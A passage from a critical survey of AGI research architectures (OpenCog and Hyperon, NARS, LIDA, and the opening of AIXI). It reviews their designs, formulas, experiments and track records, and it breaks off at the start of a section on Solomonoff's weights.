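| Atomspace | Scaled poorly across many machines; never tied the other parts together | Active, stable and supported |
| PLN | Not discussed | Development halted |
| MOSES | Never had the hardware to get beyond toy problems | Development halted; a version for the Atomspace is immature |
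| Attention allocation | Not discussed | Development halted |
| DeSTIN | Could recognise handwritten digits; never had the hardware to get beyond toy problems | Not listed |
| RelEx | Brittle, confused by ambiguity, no effective way to learn from raw text | Development halted |

Mahoney added that OpenCog had no knowledge base and that investors and developers had lost interest. He was perhaps too dismissive in places, since genomic data and clinicians' notes are narrow problems but not toy ones. On the whole, though, the maintainers' own verdict is close to his. They file the halted components under "fossils" and describe them as "educational and fun", but say they "turned out to be unworkable".

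Goertzel answered on 9 February. He admitted that he hadn't attracted the money he had hoped for and that progress had been slower than expected, but he thought the basic architecture and the ideas behind it were still sound. He compared OpenCog to neural networks, whose inventors also failed to get enough money in the 1960s and early 1970s and had to wait decades for suitable hardware. He also thought Mahoney exaggerated the importance of hardware and underrated what better algorithms could do.

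Neural networks succeeded after a period of neglect, but that doesn't mean OpenCog will, since many methods are neglected for good reason. When better hardware arrived, neural network researchers could show that larger networks trained on more data did better at the same tasks. OpenCog's developers had no comparable results suggesting that a larger Atomspace would make the system more intelligent.

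Goertzel has since moved closer to Mahoney's view of hardware. He told Rutt that the success of language models had increased his respect for scale, and that even the right algorithm may do very little without the infrastructure to run it on huge amounts of data. He hoped that OpenCog would also suddenly gain new abilities as it grew.

In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues likewise attributed the old system's limits mainly to problems with scalability and ease of use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a deep-learning library, but the combination ran slowly. The new system keeps the same core theory of how a mind works. Their diagnosis is more hopeful than the maintainers' because it implies that the old methods could work on a better foundation. If it is correct, a faster OpenCog should be able to do things the old one couldn't.

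### Hyperon and MeTTa

Around 2020 several developers decided to rebuild OpenCog almost from scratch under the name Hyperon. Vepstas instead continued to work on the original system, now known as OpenCog Classic. Hyperon keeps the idea of an Atomspace but drops the truth value and attention value that every Atom used to carry, because many Atoms never needed them. Its main new feature is a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are pieces of the Atomspace.

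Potapov gives the example of a MeTTa program that holds the facts that Fritz croaks and that Fritz eats flies, along with two rules: anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and frogs are green. When a user asks whether Fritz is green, the program follows the rules back to the facts and answers "True". When a user asks about Sam, about whom it has no facts, it returns the unanswered part of the question, whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "False". A user can also ask which animal is green and get Fritz. In most languages a programmer would have to write separate code for that, but MeTTa can fill in unknowns on either side of a rule.

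A MeTTa program can search, reason about and rewrite the rules because they are stored in the Atomspace next to the facts. In OpenCog Classic, programmers wrote most of their scripts in a separate language, Scheme, so the system couldn't easily treat its own procedures as knowledge. Goertzel wants an AGI that can eventually improve its own code, and MeTTa is an advance for that purpose.

This flexibility has drawbacks. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, points out that programmers can rename almost anything in MeTTa, so a definition can become unreadable and still work. One developer used a comma to stand for a pair, and his code broke when the team later gave the comma a special meaning in searches. Goertzel had avoided creating a new language for the original OpenCog because he had seen researchers set out to build AGI and spend their careers on programming languages instead. He thought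 Hyperon was different because the team already had prototypes and knew what it needed the language to do.

The released software is still at an early stage. The ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, announced "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" at the Web Summit in Lisbon, together with a blockchain network for AI agents. Goertzel said at the event that the team now had extremely fast and scalable versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa. According to the announcement, this applies only to sparse tasks with many patterns to match, and later modules will handle denser workloads. In February 2026 OpenCog published version 0.2.10 of its Hyperon package and described the system as "pre-alpha", an earlier stage than the name "Alpha 1" implies.

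Speed has clearly improved. Patrick Hammer's program PeTTa translates MeTTa into the older logic language Prolog. In a forum post, *MeTTa language transpiler*, Hammer estimates that PeTTa is on average at least 500 times as fast as Hyperon's experimental interpreter, though he had not yet linked the benchmarks. He also explains that the interpreter lacks most optimisations, so much of the gain comes from a slow starting point. TrueAGI, a company working on Hyperon, has released a new version of PLN that runs on PeTTa. In one of its examples, about a flying raven, PLN weighs conflicting evidence about a category of animals, much as in the penguin problem.

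These releases make it easier to run the experiments that OpenCog Classic was too slow for. They don't yet show that the methods work better together, or that Hyperon can do tasks its predecessor couldn't. A 500-fold speed-up also helps less than it might seem when the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the depth of a search. If every step offers ten choices, the search can go fewer than three steps deeper in the same time.

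Much of the recent published work is still about theory. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel (2025) presented the system to that year's AGI conference as "a practical path" to beneficial AGI. *Intensional Inheritance Between Concepts* (2025) uses information theory to interpret one of the relations that PLN reasons about, and *ActPC-Geom* (2025) is about speeding up predictive coding, a way of training networks in which each part learns to predict its input. In a related paper, *ActPC-Chem* (2024), Goertzel returns to the question of how the methods should cooperate. He proposes a common mathematical language for them, a probabilistic form of what he calls "graph structured lambda theory", and hypothesizes that it might finally produce cognitive synergy.

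## NARS: one logic for reasoning with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang worked on Novamente, OpenCog's predecessor, but his own project, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), takes nearly the opposite approach. It has one language for its knowledge, one family of inference rules and one memory. Instead of getting many methods to cooperate, as Goertzel had to, Wang has to show that a single method can handle learning, planning and acting as well as reasoning.

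### Intelligence as coping with shortage

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while working with too little knowledge and too few resources, a condition he calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). In *NARS*, a set of slides about the project, Wang explains that AIKR requires a system to work with finite processing capacity, operate in real time, and accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A chess computer has a finite processor and plays against a clock, but it fails the last requirement because it can't accept a question about the weather.

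By this definition, a system's intelligence depends on what it can learn to do rather than what it can already do. A new NARS with an empty memory would count as intelligent, while Deep Blue wouldn't. Wang wanted a definition that included ordinary people but excluded typical animals and computers, and it isn't clear that he found one. A rat has a small brain, often has to act quickly, and can learn its way through an unfamiliar maze, so it seems to qualify too. Wang could reply that intelligence comes in degrees, but AIKR alone doesn't explain why people have so much more of it than rats.

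Under AIKR, any belief may turn out to be wrong, so the system can't treat any as an axiom, which is why Wang calls the logic non-axiomatic. The system also can't guarantee the best answer, only one that is reasonable given the evidence and time it had.

Wang's case for a single logic starts from the same definition. He sees intelligence as one principle, so he looks for one technique that follows it, whereas someone who sees intelligence as a collection of abilities will choose the best technique for each and combine them. He also gives a practical argument in *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*. Modules based on different theories can easily exchange data, but they interpret it differently, and when a hybrid system fails it is hard to tell which part is to blame. If a unified system fails, its designers at least learn the limits of one technique.

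This fits OpenCog's history rather well. But Wang also names two single-technique projects that failed, the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation. He thinks they may have chosen the wrong aim or the wrong technique, and claims only that the unified approach is "not as obviously wrong as many people currently believe".

### What counts as evidence

NARS stores its knowledge in a formal language called Narsese. A basic statement joins two terms with an arrow, as in "bird → animal", which means that birds are a special case of animals. A term's meaning consists of its known special cases and generalisations, so the meaning changes as the system learns.

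Suppose the system has information about four kinds of bird: robins, crows, swans and penguins. All but the penguins fly, so "bird → flyer" has three pieces of evidence for it and one against. Shared properties count as well. If flyers have wings and birds have wings, that makes one more piece in favour. The positive evidence, w⁺, is then 4, and the total evidence, w, is 5. NARS turns these amounts into two numbers:

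frequency = w⁺ / w = 4/5 = 0.8

confidence = w / (w + k) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83, with k = 1.

Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. Confidence depends only on how much evidence there is. With k = 1, confidence is the present evidence as a share of the total after one more piece arrives, so it approaches 1 but never reaches it. A statement with no evidence has a confidence of 0, which doesn't mean it is false.

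A running system rarely counts cases like this. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) explains that statements arrive with their numbers attached or get them from inference, and the counting only defines the unit of measurement. By default, one widely used version of NARS gives a statement the user types a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. That confidence corresponds to nine pieces of evidence, so the system gives a single sentence from its user a lot of weight.

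### Deduction, induction and revision

Deduction can be shown with the pond from the OpenCog example, where 80% of the animals are birds and 90% of birds can fly. If both statements have a confidence of 0.9, NARS concludes that the pond's animals can fly with

frequency = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

confidence = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58.

PLN's answer was 0.79 because it also estimated how many of the other animals could fly. NARS keeps no background statistics for its terms, so it counts only the flyers it can infer through birds and lowers the confidence of its answer.

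If all the pond's birds are penguins, 0.72 is far too high as well. But a confidence of 0.58 corresponds to only about 1.4 pieces of evidence, so the system can correct it quickly. A direct report that 20% of the pond's animals can fly, with the usual confidence of 0.9, would lower the frequency to 0.27.

Induction generalises from examples. If swans are birds and swans swim, perhaps birds swim. When both premises have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, they supply 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece of evidence. The conclusion has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. A single example supplies at most one piece of evidence, so a conclusion drawn from it can't have a confidence above 0.5.

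Gulls provide a second example of the same strength. The revision rule adds the evidence from both examples, giving a total of 1.62 pieces and a confidence of 1.62/2.62, or about 0.62. If the system then learns about a bird that doesn't swim, the frequency falls to 0.67 but the confidence rises to 0.71, because contrary evidence also adds to the total.

Revision works only if the two beliefs being merged are independent. NARS tags each belief with the inputs it came from and doesn't merge two beliefs that share an input. This stops the system from counting one observation twice. It can still count a rumour twice if two inputs repeat it, because each input gets its own tag.

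### How closely NARS agrees with PLN

PLN began as an attempt to bring some of the strengths of NARS into ordinary probability theory. In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024), Goertzel asked how closely the two systems agree when PLN has no reliable background statistics. He multiplied each conclusion's strength by its confidence, called the product its "power", and worked through three examples by hand. One used abduction, a guess that two things are related because they share a property. For example, gulls swim and seabirds swim, so perhaps gulls are seabirds.

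The table shows his results, with a last column that recalculates them using the formulas in Wang's slides and k = 1.

| Inference | PLN | NARS, as Goertzel calculated it | NARS, with Wang's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

Goertzel found an exact match for deduction and a near match for induction, but he used a different deduction formula from the one Xu calls standard and set k to 0.5 rather than the usual 1. With Xu's standard formula and k = 1, both matches disappear and only abduction gets closer to a match.

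Goertzel had tried more examples than these and thought the differences were generally not huge. But he acknowledged that the systems usually give extremely different answers to a single inference once PLN has good background statistics. None of the examples used real data, so they can't show which system is right more often.

### Nine layers of the same logic

Wang extends Non-Axiomatic Logic, or NAL, in nine levels, from statements like "Robins are birds" to plans for tasks like unlocking a door.

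| Levels | What they add | What the system can then represent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links between simple terms | A robin is a kind of bird |
| 2–4 | Similarity, sets and relations | Swans resemble geese |
| 5–6 | Statements about statements, if-then rules and variables | Peter knows that birds are animals; every key opens every lock |
| 7–8 | Time, actions and goals | Pressing the switch when the light is on turns it off |
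| 9 | Self-monitoring and self-control | Facts about the system's own reasoning |

The higher levels reuse much of the lower ones. The rule that links robins to animals through birds also links rain to skidding cars through wet roads, using the same formula for confidence. Wang would count this as a success for the unified approach because he didn't need a separate theory of if-then reasoning.

Actions work in much the same way. Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, gives an example in which the system twice receives the sequence "see food, grab, have food". It forms a rule from the sequence, and when it next sees food and has the goal of having some, it grabs. To choose whether to act, it combines frequency f and confidence c into an expectation:

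expectation = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5.

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5. A rule with a frequency of 1 has an expectation of 0.72 at a confidence of 0.45 and 0.81 at a confidence of 0.62. The system acts when the expectation passes a threshold that the user can adjust. Longer plans are less certain to work. Brady warns that success depends on settings such as the number of reasoning steps allowed.

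### Choosing what to think about

Like PLN, NARS could derive far more conclusions than it has time for, so it gives every concept, task and belief a priority. A concept collects everything the system has stored about one term, and a task is a question, a goal or a new piece of knowledge. At each step, the system picks a concept at random, favoring those with higher priority, and then picks a task and a belief inside it in the same way. It applies whatever rules fit, stores the results and adjusts the priorities. When memory is full, it deletes the items with the lowest priority.

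The two premises of a basic inference share a term, so the system can find both inside one concept without searching its whole memory. It can also stop at any moment and give its best answer so far. But the same question may get different answers at different times, and their quality depends on how well the priorities guide the search.

*Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) calls this procedure "very naive" and says it struggles to eliminate useless inferences in the time available. It suggests training the reasoner by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices to make. NARS does adjust its priorities with experience, but Wang fixed the method of adjustment by hand. He left changes to that method to a separate evolutionary process that would compare many versions of the system.

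An experiment on supermarket shelves suggests that the criticism is justified. In *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice*, Latapie, Kilic and colleagues (2021), including Wang, used NARS to interpret images from a shop camera. They believed this was the first use of NARS for visual reasoning in real time. Conventional software reduced each image to rectangles, which NARS then classified as shelves, products or something else. It had four hand-written rules, one of which was that a rectangle lined up with a shelf may also be a shelf.

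One scene contained 152 rectangles, which became 1,478 lines of Narsese. The reasoner performed poorly with so much conflicting input. Latapie and colleagues then added a separate attention filter, which gave the reasoner small, overlapping regions one at a time and combined the results. Over ten tests in four settings, accuracy rose from 46.30% to 94.73%.

The higher score is impressive for a system with four rules and no training images, though the experiment didn't compare it with a trained image recogniser. The lower score is more revealing, because Wang designed NARS for exactly this situation, with more information than time to process it, and its own priorities weren't enough to handle it. Calling all 152 rectangles in the scene products would have scored 70%, since 107 of them were.

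### The software and its record

At the time of the 2006 AGI workshop, Wang wrote that he had mostly finished everything in NARS up to variables and if-then rules, and that reasoning about actions and goals should take a few more years. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a paper from a rival project called AERA, reported a working version of NARS up to level six and expected a full one in "months or years". It called the design elegant in some ways but possibly too complicated, and conceded that NARS was better than AERA at abstraction.

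Most of the later work has centred on two implementations. OpenNARS is an open-source version in Java, and its ultimate goal, according to its project page, is still a thinking machine. According to Wang's slides, OpenNARS covers most of the design, but its working examples "only cover simple cases". OpenNARS for Applications, or ONA, is a faster version in C that focuses on acting in real time. Patrick Hammer, who also wrote PeTTa, wrote it with a colleague. Wang still listed level nine as current work in 2025, so the last part of the plan has taken much longer than a few years.

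Most applications have been modest. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) describes a system in which NARS uses the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles to warn drivers. As with the shelves, other software handles the vision and NARS reasons about the output.

Narsese has also discouraged newcomers, according to Brady, because its programs are dense with symbols. His DriftScript makes NARS easier to use, but no more capable. It lets people write "believe", "ask" and "goal" instead of symbols, then translates the program into Narsese. In 12 test programs, the reasoner produced the same output from the translations as from hand-written Narsese.

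Xu found a problem in the logic itself. Users of NARS had usually expressed "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Suppose pressing a button usually causes no pain, but often hurts when a light is on. The system may conclude that pressing leads to "not hurt", and so press the button to avoid pain even when the light is on. Xu instead represents things to avoid as "anti-goals", separate from ordinary goals. In four small tests with a light and a button, a minimal system with this change pressed or held back as it should. The change seems sensible, but it is surprising that such a basic problem was still unsettled after more than thirty years of work on NARS.

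Xu also contrasts NARS with reinforcement learning. A standard reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest expected reward, even if every action is bad. NARS acts only when an action has enough support, and otherwise does nothing. Xu acknowledges that a programmer can give a reinforcement learner a "do nothing" option too, so it isn't clear how much the difference matters in practice. He leaves a systematic comparison to later research. His tests lasted 160 steps, half of them spent trying out the button, and a simple reinforcement learner could probably have solved them too.

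### Translating English into Narsese

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, propose using a language model to get ordinary text into NARS. The model translates an English problem into formal logic, a conventional program converts that into Narsese, and ONA works out the answer. Gabriel and Wang argue that language models are good with words but unreliable at multi-step logic. The two papers they cite for this are from 2023, so the claim may not hold for current models.

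Their dataset contains 1,000 artificial reasoning problems, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each consists of some facts and rules, plus a claim to be judged true, false or uncertain. In one, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and the claim is that Jasiah is not innovative. Nothing in the facts bears on innovation, so the right answer is "uncertain". The hardest problems take six to nine steps of reasoning.

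ONA runs for 20 cycles before it gets the question. A frequency of at least 0.5 counts as true, one of at most 0.05 as false, and anything else, including no answer, as uncertain. A translation that produced nothing usable would therefore be scored correct on every problem whose right answer is "uncertain". Gabriel and Wang recommend reporting how often the translated programs run, which would reveal such failures.

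The researchers haven't yet tested the full pipeline. The problems came with formal logic already written, so no language model had to translate the English. They also kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly, which guaranteed its perfect score on the dataset. They trained a small language model, Phi-2, on the problems, but it predicts the answer directly and never uses NARS. They call its behaviour "encouraging" but give no accuracy figure. The work gives other researchers a test they can use, but it isn't evidence that NARS improves a language model's reasoning.

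### A different goal, and an empty memory

In the abstract of a recent talk, Wang presents NARS as "a fundamentally different vision of AGI", and he doesn't think it should be judged by how well it competes with language models. Language models learn from what people have written and are meant to do what people can do, whereas NARS would learn from its own experience, which may be quite unlike a person's. It might therefore behave intelligently without seeming human.

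Wang also sees a difference in how NARS and language models reason. In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) separates learned rules, such as "lightning is followed by thunder", from rules of inference, such as deriving Q from P and "if P then Q". NARS has its rules of inference built in. A language model can learn about a rule of inference, but Wang argues that it will hold the rule as one more pattern in its data, with nothing to ensure it follows the rule every time.

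Wang grants that language models solve many reasoning problems anyway, and that each new version usually fixes some of the last one's mistakes. His argument is strongest for tasks where someone needs to check every step, and weaker as a claim about what language models can achieve, since a system can be reliable in practice without a built-in guarantee. People aren't born with a written logic either, although he suggests that evolution gave them some innate rules.

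A more serious difficulty for NARS is where its knowledge will come from. Wang compares a new NARS to a baby with "great potential, but little instinct". He expected it to learn from existing databases such as Cyc, from the internet, from human tutors, and from reading once it had learned a natural language. He treated this knowledge as an optional addition to the core system, because he thinks intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge rather than having a lot of it.

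That may be right as a definition, but a system that starts with nothing still needs a way to learn on a very large scale, and nobody has built one for NARS. Wang's proposed sources of knowledge all have problems: databases need translating into Narsese, tutors are slow, and the system can't learn by reading until it understands language, which seems to require a great deal of knowledge. Language models avoid most of these problems because gradient descent works directly on raw text. They train on trillions of words, while the NARS in the supermarket experiment struggled with 1,478 lines.

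Wang pointed out that engineers could freely copy one educated NARS, so they would need to solve the problem only once. He now lists language models among the tools NARS can use, and a good translator could turn large amounts of text into Narsese. NARS would then have to judge how much to trust each sentence, and a thousand copies of one news story would look like a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

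Much of what such a combined system knew would also come from the language model, which makes it harder to tell what NARS adds. Researchers could test this by giving the same language model the same problems with and without NARS, including some in which later facts overturn earlier ones. Wang designed NARS to revise its beliefs, so it ought to be most likely to help with those problems.

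## LIDA: a software model of the human cognitive cycle

Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, wanted software that thinks in the same steps as people and at about the same speed, whereas Pei Wang was content for NARS to think quite differently from a person. Franklin's system, LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), is both a scientific model of human cognition and a design for intelligent machines, and it could succeed as one without succeeding as the other.

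### IDA and the Navy's sailors

LIDA grew out of IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which Franklin's group built for the US Navy. When a sailor's tour of duty ends, a personnel officer called a detailer negotiates the next posting. The Navy employed about 280 full-time detailers, and in the late 1990s it began paying the group to automate their work.

*IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* (Franklin, 2003) gives an example of a negotiation. A sailor emails to ask for a job near San Diego. IDA interprets the message, checks Navy databases and replies. The sailor asks for a post at a Marine base. IDA refuses because the sailor has to go to sea, but lets the sailor wait two weeks for the next list of jobs. After a dozen or so emails over a couple of months, the sailor accepts a post on a ship that operates from San Diego.

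This was an ambitious task for the time, since IDA had to handle ordinary emails, Navy policy and a sailor's preferences together. IDA was running by 2003, and detailers who watched it typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." Franklin reported that it had passed tests to their satisfaction, but he gave no success rate and didn't claim that the Navy had let it assign real postings.

He also planned a much larger version, in which more than 300,000 sailors would each have an agent to bargain for them. He admitted that a single system of that size was impossible, so he proposed separate systems for communities of 500 to 5,000 sailors with similar skills and pay.

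The group wrote IDA's knowledge by hand, but LIDA was supposed to learn instead. Franklin thought IDA's technology could do the work of travel agents or loan officers, but he conceded that gathering and encoding the knowledge for each new job would be "a considerable chore". In *LIDA* (2014), Franklin, Madl and colleagues wrote that such handcrafting was often "prohibitively expensive, if not impossible" in complex environments.

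### The global workspace

Franklin took LIDA's overall design from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. In this theory, specialised processes run at the same time, mostly unconsciously, and compete for a shared workspace. The workspace can hold only a little information, and it broadcasts the winner's content to all the processes.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) contrasts a shared workspace with direct connections between every pair of modules. Ten modules would need 45 direct connections, but only ten connections to a workspace. The workspace is also a bottleneck, so a system that uses one needs a good way to decide what enters it.

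Baars compares the mind to a dark theatre where a spotlight lights one spot on the stage. The lit spot is what a person is conscious of, and the audience consists of specialists who can all see it and react to it. To support the theory, Baars (2013) cites experiments that compare conscious and unconscious processing in people who are awake.

When Franklin and his colleagues called information in LIDA "conscious", they meant only that the workspace had broadcast it and the rest of the system could use it. They didn't claim that LIDA had experiences.

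### From a green light to a button press

Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, built a LIDA agent for a very simple task. It watches a simulated light and has to press a button as soon as the light turns from red to green. In LIDA, this takes one "cognitive cycle":

1. The agent samples the light every 20 simulated milliseconds. A feature detector for green runs every 30 ms and activates a node that stands for "green light".
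2. The node enters a temporary memory, where LIDA assembles its model of the current situation. In a richer task, the model would also include related memories and the relations between objects.
3. Small programs known as attention codelets search this model for anything new, urgent or important. They put what they find into the global workspace, where the most active candidate wins.
4. The workspace broadcasts the winner, here the green light, to the rest of the system.
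5. Procedural memory holds templates that link a situation to an action and its expected result. The broadcast activates the template for pressing the button, the action selection module chooses it, and the agent presses.

Madl and colleagues estimated how long these steps take in people. Perception takes 80–100 ms, the broadcast begins 200–280 ms after the light changes, and choosing an action takes another 60–110 ms, so a full cycle lasts 260–390 ms. They inferred these figures from brain experiments. For example, magnetic pulses to the visual system disrupt sight most when delivered 80–100 ms after an image appears and have little effect after that.

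These were working estimates for very simple tasks, most of which required no memory recall. The group's figures for the whole cycle have also varied. Franklin and colleagues put it at about 200–300 ms. *Embodied Intelligence* (Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues, 2022) gives 200–500 ms, and the Cognitive Computing Research Group's tutorial *Mind According to LIDA* gives 300–600 ms. Almost any quick human response would fit somewhere in those ranges.

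Each broadcast is also supposed to trigger learning. LIDA can add a node for a new kind of object, store a memory of the event or create a new template for action, and it strengthens existing ones. It stores new items on the slightest justification, and those it doesn't use fade. After the green light, for instance, it could store a memory of the event and strengthen the link between "green" and "press".

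In 2014, Franklin and colleagues still described LIDA's learning as "mostly conceptual". IDA had a working version of procedural learning, and the team was building perceptual learning into a simulated infant vervet monkey that learns alarm calls for predators. But in its published experiments, LIDA relied heavily on knowledge that programmers had built in.

More complicated thinking takes many cycles. Franklin and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist William James to explain how a thirsty person might choose a drink. One codelet proposes orange juice, and another objects that it is too sweet. A third proposes beer, which meets the objection that it is too early in the day. Then a supporter points out that juice is nutritious. Each thought must win the competition for a broadcast, and the system acts when the objections stop. To keep the proposals and objections from repeating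 forever, LIDA's designers suggested weakening a proposal each time it returns and allowing less time for each new round. IDA could make decisions this way, but LIDA's version was still unfinished.

### The agents' results against human data

The green-light agent took 283 ms on average over 30 trials, while people take about 200 ms. Madl and colleagues thought people were faster mainly because they anticipate the light, which LIDA couldn't do. This is plausible, since people do react faster to predictable events, but the experiment didn't test it.

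The researchers' choice of settings also nearly guaranteed the result. They chose settings that would produce a broadcast 200–280 ms after the light changed, and they set action selection to run every 110 ms, so the agent was bound to respond in roughly 200–390 ms. The task hardly tested global workspace theory, because the workspace held only one candidate and only one action was ever applicable.

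A second agent repeated an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport. People watched a line jump repeatedly upwards through 12 positions on a screen. When it moved fast enough, they saw 12 flickering lines and no movement. In half of the trials the line started slowly and sped up, and in the others it started fast and slowed down. The table gives the time for one full pass, in milliseconds, at which the movement disappeared. In the half-screen version, a pass included a blank period as long as the movement.

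| Version | Direction | People | LIDA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half screen | Speeding up | 95.5 | 96 |
| Half screen | Slowing down | 81.4 | 96 |
| Full screen | Speeding up | 86.2 | 84 |
| Full screen | Slowing down | 70.7 | 84 |

Allport wanted to know whether consciousness comes in separate moments, like the frames of a film. If the moments never overlapped, the times for the two directions should have differed by a factor of two, and they didn't. LIDA also has separate moments, but important content can carry over from one to the next, so the agent's times don't differ by a factor of two either.

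The agent's times are very close to people's when the line speeds up, but 13–15 ms too long when it slows down. This may not matter much, because Madl and colleagues regarded the human difference between the two directions as statistically insignificant. A bigger problem is that a rival theory, in which the conscious moment slides forward continuously, also predicts no difference. The experiment therefore shows that LIDA's separate moments are possible, but gives no reason to prefer them to a continuously sliding one.

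In a third experiment, a coloured cue appeared on the left or right of a screen for 200 ms, and a target appeared 20 ms later. People and the agent both took 360 ms on average when the target was on the same side as the cue and 380 ms when it was on the other side. Franklin and colleagues suggested that a cue on the same side had already prepared the correct response, and that preparing it took an extra 20 ms when the cue was on the other side.

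The fourth and most demanding experiment modeled the attentional blink, in which people looking for two targets in a rapid series of pictures often miss the second if it comes 200–500 ms after the first. In *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink*, Madl and Franklin showed an agent a new picture every 107 ms and had it look for vehicles among faces. The two vehicles appeared either back to back or with one or three faces between them. The agent reproduced the blink, including the recovery at the longest gap.

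This time the competition for the workspace affected the result. After the agent finds a vehicle, its attention system becomes less active for a while, so a face can win the broadcast instead of the second vehicle. Madl and Franklin based this drop in activity on recordings of neurons in a monkey's brainstem. They also explained in words why, for example, people miss fewer targets while listening to music, but simulated only the basic effect.

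### What a match with people is worth

Madl and colleagues set a good standard for judging such results. Programmers can make a model with many settings fit almost any one experiment, so the test is whether the same settings work for many different experiments. If they don't, the model needs revision.

The attentional blink agent partly meets this standard. Madl and Franklin kept the settings from the earlier agents but added the drop in attention, which accounts for much of the blink. A stronger test would be to use the model unchanged to predict the result of an experiment not yet run on people.

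Matching a human reaction time also does little to distinguish LIDA from its competitors. Madl and colleagues quote times to perceive, think and respond of about 235 ms for ACT-R, 200 ms for EPIC and 240 ms for the Model Human Processor. ACT-R and EPIC coordinate their modules with if-then rules rather than a global broadcast. Since such different designs produce similar times, the times alone can't show which one resembles the mind. Madl and colleagues acknowledged that their results proved neither the cognitive cycle nor its timings.

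LIDA is therefore a reasonable candidate scientific theory with fairly little evidence behind it. It brings perception, memory, attention and action into one account, and some of its claims are specific enough to test. But by 2014 the group had only four small simulations, while ACT-R had about thirty years of work behind it. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) seems about right in treating IDA and LIDA as "conceptual evidence" that global workspace theory can produce human-like functions.

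### LIDA as a route to AGI

Franklin also presented LIDA as a way to build general intelligence. He titled one paper "A Foundational Architecture for Artificial General Intelligence", and the Cognitive Computing Research Group, which he founded at Memphis, arranged a LIDA tutorial at the 2011 AGI conference. The best argument for this approach is that attention makes the problem a machine has to solve much smaller. A machine in the real world faces a huge number of combinations of objects, memories and possible actions, and LIDA's workspace is meant to pick out the few that matter in every cycle.

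The experiments provide very little evidence of whether the design would work on a large scale. The agents dealt with two colours, 12 lines or a choice between vehicles and faces. Programmers hard-coded the Allport agent's 12 nodes and two action templates, and gave the blink agent its task instructions in advance. None of the four experiments tested the design by giving one agent a series of new tasks, without new code, and measuring how quickly it learned them. Nor did any of them add more and more irrelevant objects to see whether the agent still attended to the right ones.

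Matching human timing isn't an advantage for AGI. The green-light agent would react faster if its programmers let the attention codelets run more often than every 200 ms, but it would be a worse model of a person. IDA, the older program, did a far more useful job than any of the four LIDA agents, using handwritten knowledge.

Franklin's group also planned more practical uses. In 2014 it was working on putting LIDA into a PR2, a humanoid robot, because its existing agents ran only in simulated environments. According to the University of Memphis' *IDA and LIDA*, Steve Strain, Sean Kugele and Franklin also described MAX, a medical-diagnosis agent, that year. Kugele was still giving talks on LIDA's robotics applications in 2021. These projects broadened LIDA's intended uses, but they didn't demonstrate general ability on the scale the group had aimed for.

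### After Franklin

Franklin retired in December 2013 but continued his research, according to the University of Memphis' *Stan Franklin*. He died on 23 January 2023, aged 91. Much of the group's late work was theoretical, including how LIDA might account for skilled bodily movement or a person's sense of self.

The group now appears to be inactive. In September 2026, the newest papers in its archive, Cognitive Computing Research Group's *CCRG Papers*, were from 2023, and the latest announcement on its home page was from June 2021. The University of Memphis department page *Cognitive Computing Research Group* still listed Franklin as director in February 2026. The group put its software on GitHub, so other researchers can continue the work.

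Some researchers have reused LIDA's central idea with language models. Romero and colleagues proposed a LIDA-inspired design for language-model agents in 2023. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitoring programs that compete to broadcast a signal when an agent's tools have problems, but presents this as an engineering technique rather than a model of the mind. Other researchers are looking for a global workspace inside trained language models, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a way to check whether one actually performs the computation.

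## AIXI: what the theory of an ideal agent proves

Stan Franklin based LIDA on what psychologists knew about people. Marcus Hutter instead asked what the best possible decision-maker would do if it knew nothing about its surroundings and had unlimited time to compute. He published his answer, AIXI, in March 2000 in a 62-page report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a single equation, with no separate modules for memory, language or attention. Mathematicians can therefore prove theorems about it, which is hard to do for a system like OpenCog.

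### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle of interaction, Hutter's agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

If the agent knew how the environment worked, it could find the best plan by checking every possible course of events. Since it doesn't, AIXI takes its probabilities from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, meaning that a computer program could in principle work out the odds of each response.

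### Solomonoff's weights

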